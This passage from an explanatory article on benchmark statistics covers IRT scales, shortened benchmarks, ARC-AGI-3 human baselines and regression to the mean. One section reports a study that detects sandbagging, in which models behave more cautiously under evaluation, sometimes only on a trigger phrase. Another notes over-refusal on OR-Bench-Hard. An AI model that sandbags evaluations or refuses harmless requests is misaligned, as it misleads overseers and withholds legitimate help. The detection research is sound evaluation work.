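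These splits separate individual models but not model families. The pool contains 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, so most held-out Qwen models have close relatives among those used to choose the items. The results are therefore better evidence about the next Qwen release than about a model from a new developer.

### What a single safety scale would reward

The same study shows how quickly optimism grows as a scale becomes more flexible. The team fitted all the benchmarks together, with one to four separate abilities per model, and compared the fit on the models used for fitting with the fit on held-out models. The table converts their totals into average log loss per answer.

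| Abilities per model | In-sample | Held-out | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.416 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.394 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.384 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.380 | 0.042 |

Adding a fourth ability lowers the in-sample loss by 0.011 but the held-out loss by only 0.003. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues choose three, though they consider only the need for at least two firmly established.

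One ability is not enough because some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Models that refuse more harmful requests on HarmBench tend to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing counts as a failure. When the team fitted a single ability, HarmBench items had strongly positive weights and OR-Bench-Hard items had negative ones, so a model would move down the scale by correctly answering a harmless question. The scale consistently measures roughly how readily a model refuses, but calling it "safety" would misreport it. Safety scores can also reflect general capability, which is a separate problem.

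### Removing items that strong models get wrong

IRT fits can also reveal faulty items. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items. They first fitted the ability scale to 16,300 items on which stronger models tended to do better. They then froze the abilities and fitted each item again, looking for those on which stronger models agreed less with the key.

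The models' abilities are estimated partly from the items being examined, but this leak is tiny because one item contributes little to an estimate based on thousands. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items, set aside those it judged subjective, and classified 95% of the rest as mislabelled.

A larger leak could occur if evaluators deleted every flagged item and then compared the same models. The method flagged 874 items, and the review found 81% of them mislabelled or subjective, which leaves about 166 with sound answer keys. Strong models tended to miss these items, so deleting them favours strong models. Across all 20,986 items, deleting them could add at most about 0.8 points to a lead, but it could add more on a single benchmark where many of them were concentrated.

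### A cut-off for suspicious answer patterns

A fitted scale also predicts which items a model should get right. A *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of results is, for example when it fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently under evaluation. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs this instruction applied to every item, in some only to one category of harm, and in some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

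The auditors flagged a run if its statistic fell below the 10th percentile of 171 models answering normally. They flagged 28 of 31 runs with caution in one category and 29 of 30 with a trigger phrase, but only 11 of 31 with caution throughout, which mostly looks like the normal behaviour of a stricter model.

The team measured the 10% false-alarm rate on the same 171 models it used to set the cut-off. With that many models, the average bias from this is negligible, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 14%.

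The two numbers fitted for each item are another source of leakage, because they also come from this pool. There are 196 items, so the fit estimates 392 numbers. Counting two units of deviance per fitted number, the answers of each of the 171 models look more typical than a new model's by up to 4.6 units, although the priors reduce this. An honest new model is therefore somewhat more likely to be falsely flagged than the reported rate implies. This effect is too small to explain the gap between the detection rates and 10%, so the method probably does detect selective caution. An auditor who wants to accuse a particular model needs a better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

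### Shortened benchmarks and stronger models

A shortened benchmark predicts a model's score on thousands of items from its answers to a few dozen. Its designers use reference models that have already answered the full set to choose the items and to learn how the short score relates to the full one. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the best-known examples, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, keep 1 to 3% of the items. The fit doesn't use the new model's answers, which removes that source of leakage, but patterns among older models may not hold for a newer one.

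They may not hold even among models of the same generation if the pool is small. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, collected the answers of 18 frontier models to 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks. They divided the models into three groups of six, made IRT-type fits to different combinations of these groups, and checked whether the fits agreed on which prompts resemble each other. The correlation between fits ranged from 0.30 to 0.92 across benchmarks and was below 0.7 on many. Each fit appears to have used two of the three groups, so any two fits shared six models. Fits to separate pools would probably agree less.

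The team then chose 80 prompts in several ways, averaged each model's results on them, and compared the average with its full score.

| How the 80 prompts were chosen | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| To cover the range of prompt texts | 0.050 |
| At random | 0.084 |
| To cover the range of IRT-based profiles | 0.141 |
| Highest correlation with the models' total scores | 0.400 |
| Hardest according to IRT | 0.693 |

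The method in the first row chooses prompts by comparing the texts of the prompts and their reference answers, without using any model's responses. The methods in the last two rows do poorly mainly because they select unrepresentative prompts, which tend to come from a single benchmark. A set of the hardest prompts will give every model a low average, however accurately the fit measured their difficulty. The result for IRT-based profiles is better evidence of noise, because that method also tries to cover the whole range of prompts but does worse than chance.

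Predicting the scores of stronger models is harder still. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each and at most 50 items per new model. When reference models and new models came from the same random mix, a simple method that drew random items and used regression to predict the full score from the answers had an average error 37% lower than that of the plain sample average.

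*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* then used the weaker models as the reference pool and the strongest as the new models, which is closer to how developers use benchmarks. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average. The abstract of the conference version makes a slightly weaker claim, that few methods beat a simple baseline. The methods worked well only for new models whose answers resembled those of the reference models. *Anchor Points* (2023), which describes one of the earlier methods, had already reported that correlations among reference models did not carry over to every new model, and it recommends drawing the reference models from several families.

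These errors also have a typical direction. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that their method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest, because regression pulls predictions towards the middle of the pool. A developer who predicts a new model's score this way and compares it with an old model's full score will therefore tend to understate the improvement. Bowyer et al. advise against using their short tests on models much better or worse than the reference models, because such models might pass or fail every item. On a set of science questions, the method's error on the reference models was only 0.006, so checking it on those models would not reveal the problem.

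One remedy, used by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, is to predict the new model's result on every item, then correct the average by the prediction error on a random sample of items that the model has answered. Suppose the predictions average 70% over the whole benchmark and 68% on 50 random items, but the model gets 80% of those 50 right. The corrected estimate is 70 + (80 − 68), or 82%. Because the 50 items are random, the correction removes most of the bias even if the predictions are poor.

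This method beat the plain average for stronger models too, though Zhang and colleagues call the gains modest. Bowyer and colleagues also found that this type of correction was best for predicting the performance of stronger models, but their regression was more accurate for models like those in the pool.

### Scales refitted as models arrive

Some composite scores have no fixed pool, because their publishers refit them whenever new results come in. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) discusses it together with IRT. The index uses a curve similar to IRT's but fits it to whole benchmarks instead of single items, giving each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A benchmark score averages many items, so it is much less noisy than a single right or wrong answer,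 and the stretch from joint estimation should be small.

Scores can still move without any change in a model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, while a later edition of its table gives 142.7. The cause could be new models, new benchmarks or corrected results, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which. The change is small. The same Epoch page puts recent progress at about 15 points a year, so 0.4 points is about ten days of progress. It would matter only when comparing a score from one edition with a close rival's score from another.

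Revisions can be larger at the frontier. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a new fit increases the estimated gap between these two models by 5% and leaves every other model at the same estimated distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each point on the scale represents a larger difference in ability. A model at 142.3 then falls to 141.7, while a model at 170 falls to 168.1. The further a model is above the two fixed points, the more an error in the gap between them affects its score.

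The Forecasting Research Institute refits ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment for a different reason. The benchmark's questions are about events that have not yet happened, so every round needs new questions, and models that enter at different times face different ones. The adjustment treats each forecast's Brier score as the sum of a number for the model and a number for the question. This additive fit doesn't have the M/(M − 1) stretch. If two models answer all the same questions, the difference between their adjusted scores equals the difference between their raw scores.

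If two models answered different rounds, comparing them depends on the models that took part in both. Suppose an old model scores 0.20 in the first round and a new one scores 0.21 in the second. Lower is better, so the new model looks slightly worse. A third model scored 0.18 in the first round and 0.24 in the second, which suggests that the second round was harder. The new model did better than the third model by 0.03, and the old model did worse than it by 0.02, so the adjustment puts the new model ahead of the old one by 0.05.

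Chance errors in the third model's scores carry over into this estimate. If chance made its second-round score worse by 0.01, the estimate overstates the new model's lead by 0.01. If all four scores are equally noisy, the standard error of the lead is 41% larger with a single linking model than it would be if the question difficulties were known. With ten linking models whose errors are independent, it is only 5% larger. Adding linking models doesn't help if the second round was harder for all of them for a reason that didn't affect the new model, such as training data that ended too early to cover recent events.

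Evaluators could avoid these dependencies by calculating difficulty from the items alone. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes a test of sequence problems whose difficulty can be predicted, using ideas from algorithmic information theory, before any person or system has solved them. Models' answers cannot shift such a scale, but it requires items with a suitable mathematical structure, which most benchmark questions lack.

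## Scores normalised by a human or peer baseline on the same items

Evaluators often measure the difficulty of items by giving them to people. Because the resulting human baseline comes from the same items that the AI faces, it accounts for differences in difficulty, such as one puzzle taking 50 moves and another taking five. But a baseline from a handful of people also includes their luck, and evaluators may use the same people's results to decide which items stay in the benchmark.

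### How ARC-AGI-3 compares an AI with people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The Foundation tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and none had seen it before. The Foundation excluded data from online players because it couldn't be sure that a recorded run was the player's first (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*).

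The score for an AI is calculated as follows:

1. For each level of a game, take a baseline *h* from the numbers of actions that people needed to finish it.
2. If the AI finishes the level in *a* actions, give it (h/a)², up to a cap. If it doesn't finish, give it zero.
3. Average the levels of each game, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times, and so on.
4. Limit the game's score to the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. An AI that finishes the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%.
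5. Average the games.

With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. Squaring also roughly doubles the effect of any small percentage error in the baseline. *VISTA* (2026) explains that AI GameStore, another set of games, uses a plain ratio, in which evaluators divide the AI's raw score on each game by the human median and multiply by 100. A baseline that is 10% too high makes the GameStore score 9% too low, but makes an uncapped ARC-AGI-3 score 21% too high.

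### From the second-best player to the median

At launch in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and the cap was 100%. On 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the Foundation replaced the second-best result with the median and raised the cap to 115%. The median includes only players who finished the level, and if their number is even, the Foundation uses the slower of the middle two (ARC Prize).

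Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions for a level and the median finisher needed 14. That gap is realistic for ten finishers whose counts typically vary by about 30%, since the sixth-best count will then be about 1.4 times the second-best.

| Actions the AI takes | Baseline 10, cap 100% | Baseline 14, cap 115% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 12 | 69% | 115% |
| 14 | 51% | 100% |
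| 20 | 25% | 49% |
| 40 | 6% | 12% |
| Does not finish | 0% | 0% |

Below the cap, multiplying the baseline by 1.4 multiplies every score by 1.4², or 1.96. The score of an AI that takes 20 actions rises from 25% to 49%, even though the AI plays no differently.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, on at least one level, an early choice that a player had no way to judge could put the lowest possible action count out of reach. With such a tight baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate the score. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the cap stopped the good levels from making up for the bad one. In a five-level game, a player who scores 50% on level 4 and reaches the cap on all the others gets 87% under the old cap and 98% under the new one.

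The Foundation estimates that the two changes together raised scores by 0.5 percentage points, for both humans and AI. That is far less than a reader might expect from the table, for at least two reasons. Levels that an AI doesn't finish score zero under any baseline, and the AI systems of the time finished very few. The median is also the same as the second-best result if only two or three people finish a level. By the Foundation's published counts, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

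Half a point is still more than any frontier model scored at launch. The best scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If the average gain applied to that model, its score would have more than doubled. Comparing public-set scores from before and after the change is also risky because the Foundation replaced the versions of 15 of the 25 public games in the same update.

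With the higher cap, an AI can now score 100% without matching or beating the median on every level of every game, although the Foundation writes that a 100% score means it has done so. In a five-level game, an AI that takes twice the baseline on level 1 scores 25% there. If it reaches 115% on the other four levels, its weighted average is 109%, which the rule cuts to 100%.

### The noise of a small panel

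The median is less sensitive than the second-best result to one exceptional player, but it still depends on few people. If five players finish a level and their counts again vary by about 30%, the median will typically be off by about 16%. Squaring enlarges this error, so an AI that should score 49% on the level will typically score anywhere from 36% to 68%.

Most of this noise averages out over a whole test set. The Foundation's set for commercial models has 55 games, so even if the baselines for all the levels of a game were too high or too low together, a total score of 50% would typically be off by only about two points. This averaging doesn't happen in an evaluation with a single baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, therefore asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many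 people took part and what their qualifications were. For full credit, developers must also describe how they recruited the participants. The standard justifies this on the grounds that small samples produce noisy baselines, and that this has been a frequent problem in machine learning.

Because each level has its own baseline, noise in the baselines can also change which of two models leads. For example, suppose model A finishes two equally weighted levels in 12 and 30 actions, and model B finishes them in 20 and 15. With a baseline of 10 on both levels, A leads 40% to 35%. If the baseline on the second level is 14 instead, B leads 56% to 46%.

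The median also covers only the players who finished a level, so the baseline is stricter on levels that fewer people can finish. If all ten players finish, the baseline is the sixth-best result. If five finish, it is the third-best, and if two finish, it is the second-best. On levels that few people finish, an AI that matches the baseline has therefore done better than most of the people who tried the game. Players earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing for saving actions, so they may have used more actions than they needed, which would make the baseline more lenient.

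These details matter less when the lead is large. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a run in which OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. If the median player needs 14 actions on a level and the second-best player needs 10, 52% fewer than the median would be about seven, which beats both. The harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory, affected the total score much more. Astra's best result was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

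### What "100% solvable by humans" establishes

The Foundation summarised the launch results by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games while frontier AI scores below 1%. The 100% means that at least two people independently finished each game on their first attempt. This shows that no game is broken or impossible and that people can work out the rules without training, so an AI's zero on a game reflects something about the AI or its harness.

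But the figure could not have been lower than 100%, because the Foundation excluded or revised any game that fewer than two people finished. It tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, though some of the others may have been dropped for reasons other than being too hard. It also required that random play finish a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for the introductory levels.

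The rule also lets some very hard games through. If each player has a 10% chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten will finish it 26% of the time. Games that pass this way will have 2.3 finishers on average, whereas a new group of ten would average one. This is regression to the mean, and it makes the surviving games look easier for people than they are. Revising and retesting a game gives it another chance to pass by luck, even if the revision does nothing.

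For the 25 public games, the Foundation has published how many people tried each one and how many finished. People completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Finishers ranged from two out of 14 on one game to ten out of ten on another. The private games, on which the Foundation bases its official scores, are harder. The Foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the payments. Excluding these sessions is reasonable for measuring what people can do, but it raises the completion rate.

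*momom2's Shortform*, a post on an AI forum, called the contrast between a human score of 100% and an AI score below 1% "basically p-hacking". That seems too harsh, since the Foundation set out to build games that people can finish and disclosed the rule. The underlying complaint is right, though, because the human figure counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure averages squared efficiencies, so the two are not on the same scale.

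Putting people on the AI's scale would require scoring each player by the same formula. Working from the published graphs with help from an AI model, momom2 roughly estimated the average person's score at 40 to 80%. The public data narrow this range a little. For the five games that had exactly ten attempts, the Foundation lists how many levels each player finished. Because unfinished levels limit the game score, the average player could have scored at most 67% on these five games, even with perfect efficiency.

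The earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark had a similar gap between what some people could solve and what a typical person solved. The Foundation checked that people could solve every task, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a task solved it, which puts the average person at 53% or lower. By that measure, GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the average participant, though both would seem to be behind if the human level were taken as 100%.

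### Win rates and z-scores within a pool of models

Testing people is expensive, so evaluators often use other models as the reference. A *mean win rate* is the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over benchmarks. Early leaderboards of HELM, Stanford University's framework for testing language models, ranked models this way. A win rate puts benchmarks with different units on one scale, but it makes the order of two models depend on which other models are in the pool.

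In this invented example, A and B are the models of interest, and C and D are weaker ones that join later.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 50 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 69 | 69 | 60 | 33% | 78% |
| C | 60 | 60 | 55 | – | 44% |
| D | 59 | 59 | 54 | – | 11% |

A leads B when they are the only two models, but adding C and D puts B ahead, even though A's and B's answers haven't changed. C and D score between A and B on the third benchmark, so B's win there counts three times as much as each of its narrow losses on the other two. A developer could exploit this by submitting weak variants that beat a rival on its worst benchmark. Mean scores don't depend on which other models are in the pool, and B's is higher in both cases, at 66 to A's 63.

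Averages of z-scores have a similar weakness, because a benchmark counts for less when the pool's scores on it are more spread out. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one benchmark and trails by 5 on another, and the pool's standard deviation is 10 points on both. In z-scores, A leads by 1.0 on the first and trails by 0.5 on the second, so it is ahead overall. If a model that scores very badly on the first benchmark joins the pool and raises the standard deviation there to 25, while the second stays at 10, A's lead on the first shrinks to 0.4 and B moves ahead overall.

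### A reference forecast that has seen the outcomes

In forecasting, evaluators often measure a system against a simple reference, such as always predicting the base rate (how often events of that kind happen). The *skill score* is

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one that only equals the reference gets 0. The result depends on where the base rate comes from.

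Suppose 30 of 100 test questions turn out "yes", and in earlier years the figure was 40%. A reference that always predicts 40% has a Brier score of 0.22. One that always predicts 30% has a score of 0.21, the lowest any constant forecast can get on these questions. But nobody could have known beforehand to choose 30%. A system with a Brier score of 0.20 has a skill of 9% against the first reference and 5% against the second.

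Fitting the reference to the test period therefore makes the system look worse. The effect is usually small with a single base rate and many questions, but it grows quickly if the reference has a separate base rate for each category of question. Suppose the 100 questions fall into 20 categories of five, and the true chance of "yes" is 30% on every question. The best possible system always forecasts 30%, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. The fitted reference adapts to chance variation within each group of five, which lowers its expected score by a fifth, to 0.168. The best possible system then has a skill of about −25%.

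If two systems are scored against the same reference, their ranking stays the same. The error affects claims that a system has any skill, and comparisons of skill scores from different test periods.

### Children in their own norm group

Few studies measure the bias from including someone in their own reference group, and one of the clearest is from outside AI. In *Profiling Handwriting-Process Deviations in Developmental Dysgraphia*, Mun and El-Yacoubi (2026) built a tool that compares a child's handwriting with that of typical children. They used tablet recordings of 257 Czech children aged 8 to 12. Of these, 110 were typical writers and 147 had dysgraphia, a difficulty in learning to write.

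For each of 136 features, such as pen speed or pressure, they fitted a linear model of age and sex to the typical children only. A child's deviation was the distance from the model's prediction, divided by the standard deviation of those distances among typical children. They then averaged the deviations within 12 areas, such as writing speed or stroke size. They left the children with dysgraphia out of the fit because including them would have widened the norm and shrunk the differences the tool is meant to detect.

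To measure self-inclusion, Mun and El-Yacoubi scored each typical child against a norm fitted to all 110 typical children and against one fitted to the other 109. Leaving the child out raised the average size of the deviations by a median of 0.022 across the 12 areas, and by 0.026 at most. They call this increase negligible. It is 4 to 9% of the average deviation. The model's three fitted numbers account for an average shrinkage of 3/110, or about 3%. The rest probably comes from the standard deviation, which an unusual child inflates when included in the fit.

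The in-sample norm also biases the comparison between typical children and children with dysgraphia. Only the typical children helped to set the norm, so only they look closer to it than they are. That should exaggerate the difference between the groups, and in most areas it did, but only very slightly. Mun and El-Yacoubi measured the difference as the chance that a random child with dysgraphia scores higher than a random typical child, minus the chance of the reverse. In the area with the largest difference, the overall size of the writing, it was 0.510 when the child being scored was left out of the norm and 0.517 with the in-sample norm. No other area changed by more.

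The effect was small because the norm group was large. If Mun and El-Yacoubi had fitted the same three numbers to ten children, the children's distances from the prediction would have shrunk by about 30% on average.

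## Items selected or sorted by a reference model's answers

Benchmark builders often run a reference model on candidate items, then keep the ones it fails or sort them into easy and hard. If someone later compares a new model's answers with those used to sort the items, the new model will seem better on the hard items even if it is no better. This happens because of *regression to the mean*, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again.

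### The same model, run twice

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items. A model has a 90% chance of passing each of 500 items and a 30% chance of passing each of the other 500. The builder runs the model once on each item and keeps the items it fails. On average, the builder keeps 400 items, 50 from the easier half and 350 from the harder half.

The model scores zero on these 400 items in the run that selected them. If the builder runs the same model again, it should pass 45 of the 50 and 105 of the 350, or 150 in total. The unchanged model therefore appears to gain 37.5 points. It should score 75% on the 600 items it passed the first time, an apparent loss of 25 points. Over all 1,000 items the two effects cancel, and the score is 60% both times.

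In general, if the model's true pass rate on item *i* is pᵢ, its expected score in a second run on the items it failed is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/Σ(1 − pᵢ).

The sums run over all candidate items. An item that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to the numerator, so the effect comes from items whose result varies between runs. A larger benchmark doesn't reduce the effect, because 10,000 items in the same proportions give the same 37.5%. A stricter filter that keeps only the items the model fails twice helps only a little, since the expected score in a third run is still 31%.

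Answers also vary between runs when an evaluator makes a language model always choose the likeliest next word, rather than picking partly by chance as it usually does. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-8B this way twice on 200 maths problems. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, although nobody had trained the model between runs. Much of the variation came from the way servers process requests in batches. In a separate test, 16 of the 200 answers switched between right and wrong with 64 requests running at once, and four switched with one request at a time.

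Now suppose the new model really is better, with pass rates of 95% on the easier half and 40% on the harder half.

| Items | Old model, run used for sorting | Old model, second run | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 that the old model failed | 0% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| 600 that the old model passed | 100% | 75% | 81.3% |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 67.5% |

The new model's true gains are 10 points on the harder half of the items and 5 on the easier half. Compared with the second run, it gains 9.4 points on the "hard" items and 6.3 on the "easy" ones. The difference between these two gains is slightly too small because sorting by a single run puts some items in the wrong group. Compared with the sorting run, the new model gains 47 points on the "hard" items and loses 19 on the "easy" ones, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it had traded basic skills for advanced ones.

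### Benchmarks filtered against models

The builders of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used this kind of filter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the procedure:

1. A contributor, usually a researcher, submits a question with a short answer that a program can check.
2. Several leading language models try it. A question goes forward if they can't solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they do worse on average than random guessing.
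3. Reviewers with graduate degrees help the contributor to improve the question.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers choose the final set.

The team logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. The organisers offered co-authorship and $500,000 in prizes, which gave contributors reason to try again when the models solved a question. If a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer options. As with ARC-AGI-3's retested games, each retry gives a question another chance to stump the models by luck. A question that models have a 70% chance of solving has a 30% chance of stumping them in one test but a 66% chance of stumping them in at least one of three.

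Phan and colleagues ran models on the finished set instead of reporting the zeros from the filter. Scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1, with 13.4% for o3-mini on the text-only questions. They attribute the non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers and chose not to filter harder to remove them. They also warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The filter may even have lowered some scores below what guessing would achieve. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options. If each had five options, a model that guessed on these questions and failed all the others would score 4.8%. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. A likely reason is that the filter kept multiple-choice questions on which models of this kind tend to choose wrong options.

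Rerunning the models removes the regression to the mean, but comparing a model used in the filter with one that wasn't is still unfair. Suppose model A is the filter in the thousand-item example, and model B is just as good overall but has pass rates on individual items that are unrelated to A's. On the 400 items that A failed, B should score 60%, while A scores 37.5% in its second run. B leads by 22.5 points despite being no better overall, because A really is weak on most of those items. The lead will be smaller if B finds similar items hard.

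When builders filter a benchmark against a single model, the disadvantage falls mostly on that model. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. One part of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, leaves out most of the candidate questions that GPT-3 answered truthfully. A low score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, or for GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, is weak evidence of how that model compares with an unrelated one.

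A filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%. Expert review should remove some of them, but HLE still contained many after its review. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after experts, helped by models, corrected faulty questions and answers, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained an error. The models were unchanged, so these gains came entirely from the corrections to the items. If the checkers tended to accept answers on which models agreed, the corrected keys may slightly inflate the scores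 of similar models.

### Gains on "hard" and "easy" items

Developers often want to know where a new model has improved, and sorting the items by the old model's results is convenient. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question ten times. Llama's overall accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%, but the changes looked large when Cacioli sorted the questions by how often the older model had been right.

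| Llama 3's pass rate | Questions analysed | Reliably better with Llama 3.1 | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 80 to 100% | 187 | 0 | 105 |

The same pattern was even stronger in the Qwen models. Cacioli attributes the direction of these changes to regression towards the middle of the range, and two features of the analysis strengthen the effect. Cacioli left out questions that both models always failed or both always passed, so a question that Llama 3 never solved stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 solved it at least once, which guaranteed an improvement. Cacioli also counted a change as reliable only if it was at least two runs in ten, and questions that Llama 3 had solved once or never could not get that much worse.

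The cut-off is also too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli estimated one margin of error for all questions, most of which had nearly constant results. But if a model has a 50% chance of passing a question, two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more passes about half the time. Many of the changes labelled reliable on such questions could therefore be noise. The article also gives two different totals for Llama's reliably changed questions, 426 and 591, so the direction of the pattern is more trustworthy than its size.

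Cacioli argues that regression to the mean doesn't explain everything, because Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while Qwen 3 got worse at law. This argument is sound in principle. Sorting items by subject doesn't depend on the old model's answers, so an unchanged model should gain and lose correct answers about equally often within each subject. Sorting them into easy and hard groups does depend on those answers, so an unchanged model would seem to improve on the hard items and decline on the easy ones.

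With more runs, the old model's results sort the items more accurately. If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, items that the model fails on its only attempt have an average pass rate of 33%. The average falls to 8% for items it fails ten times out of ten, and to 0.8% for items it fails 128 times out of 128. Even a pass rate this low matters if the evaluator gives credit for a single success. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 28% chance of producing no successes in 128 attempts, and a 72% chance of producing at least one in the next 128.

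Researchers who study whether models can teach themselves new skills have used the *expansion rate*, which is the share of problems failed by the original model in all *k* attempts that the trained model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Xu, Yan and colleagues calculated it for Qwen3-8B with no further training by evaluating the model twice, with 128 attempts at each of 60 competition maths problems. The model failed 25 problems on every attempt in the first evaluation and solved seven of them in the second, an expansion rate of 28%. Over 110 comparisons of the model with itself, the average was 17.6% and the highest value was 36.4%. Models trained on their own answers scored between 16.7% and 36.4%, so the measure could not distinguish them from the original model. It did distinguish models trained on a stronger model's answers, which scored between 54.5% and 66.7%.

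Each of the seven false gains came from a single success in 128 attempts, so requiring two successes appeared to solve the problem. The stricter rule gave a false-gain rate of zero in that comparison, but 5.8% over the full 110. It looked perfect at first because Xu, Yan and colleagues had judged it on the same data that suggested it.

Sorting items by many models' answers reduces the influence of any one model's luck, but moving the boundary between the groups can change what they measure. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses models' correct answers on *saturated* items, which most of them can solve, to estimate the models' ability on the remaining items. In its strictest check, an item counts as saturated only if every model gets it right, including the models under evaluation. Items that only the weaker models fail then move into the unsaturated group.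 This changes the ability being estimated and generally brings the models under evaluation closer to the reference models. The main findings hold under this check, but the meaning of a score on "unsaturated items" still depends on where the boundary is set.

### The ImageNet-v2 dispute

Regression to the mean can also distort a benchmark when its items are sorted by people's judgements. The best-known case concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had used it to compare image classifiers for almost a decade, and had tuned so many classifiers on the same test images that good scores might not have carried over to other images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

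They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge them. At least ten workers saw each photograph in a grid of 48 and marked the photographs in the grid that showed a given kind of object. The share of workers who marked a photograph is its *selection frequency*. Workers also judged a sample of the original test images. For each of the 1,000 kinds of object, the team then drew ten new photographs so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

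Accuracy on this new set, called ImageNet-v2, was 11 to 14 points lower. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop was too large to be random variation, since the margin of error was about one point. Overfitting to the old test images also seemed unlikely, because the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed and each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If later classifiers had gained mainly by adapting to the old test, their advantage should have shrunk on the new one.

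Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder because of small differences in how people had judged them. To show how much such differences could matter, they drew two more test sets from the same photographs.

| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
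| At least 70% of workers chose them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often chosen of each kind | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%. By this measure, the matched images should have been slightly easier than the originals, yet every classifier did much worse on them.

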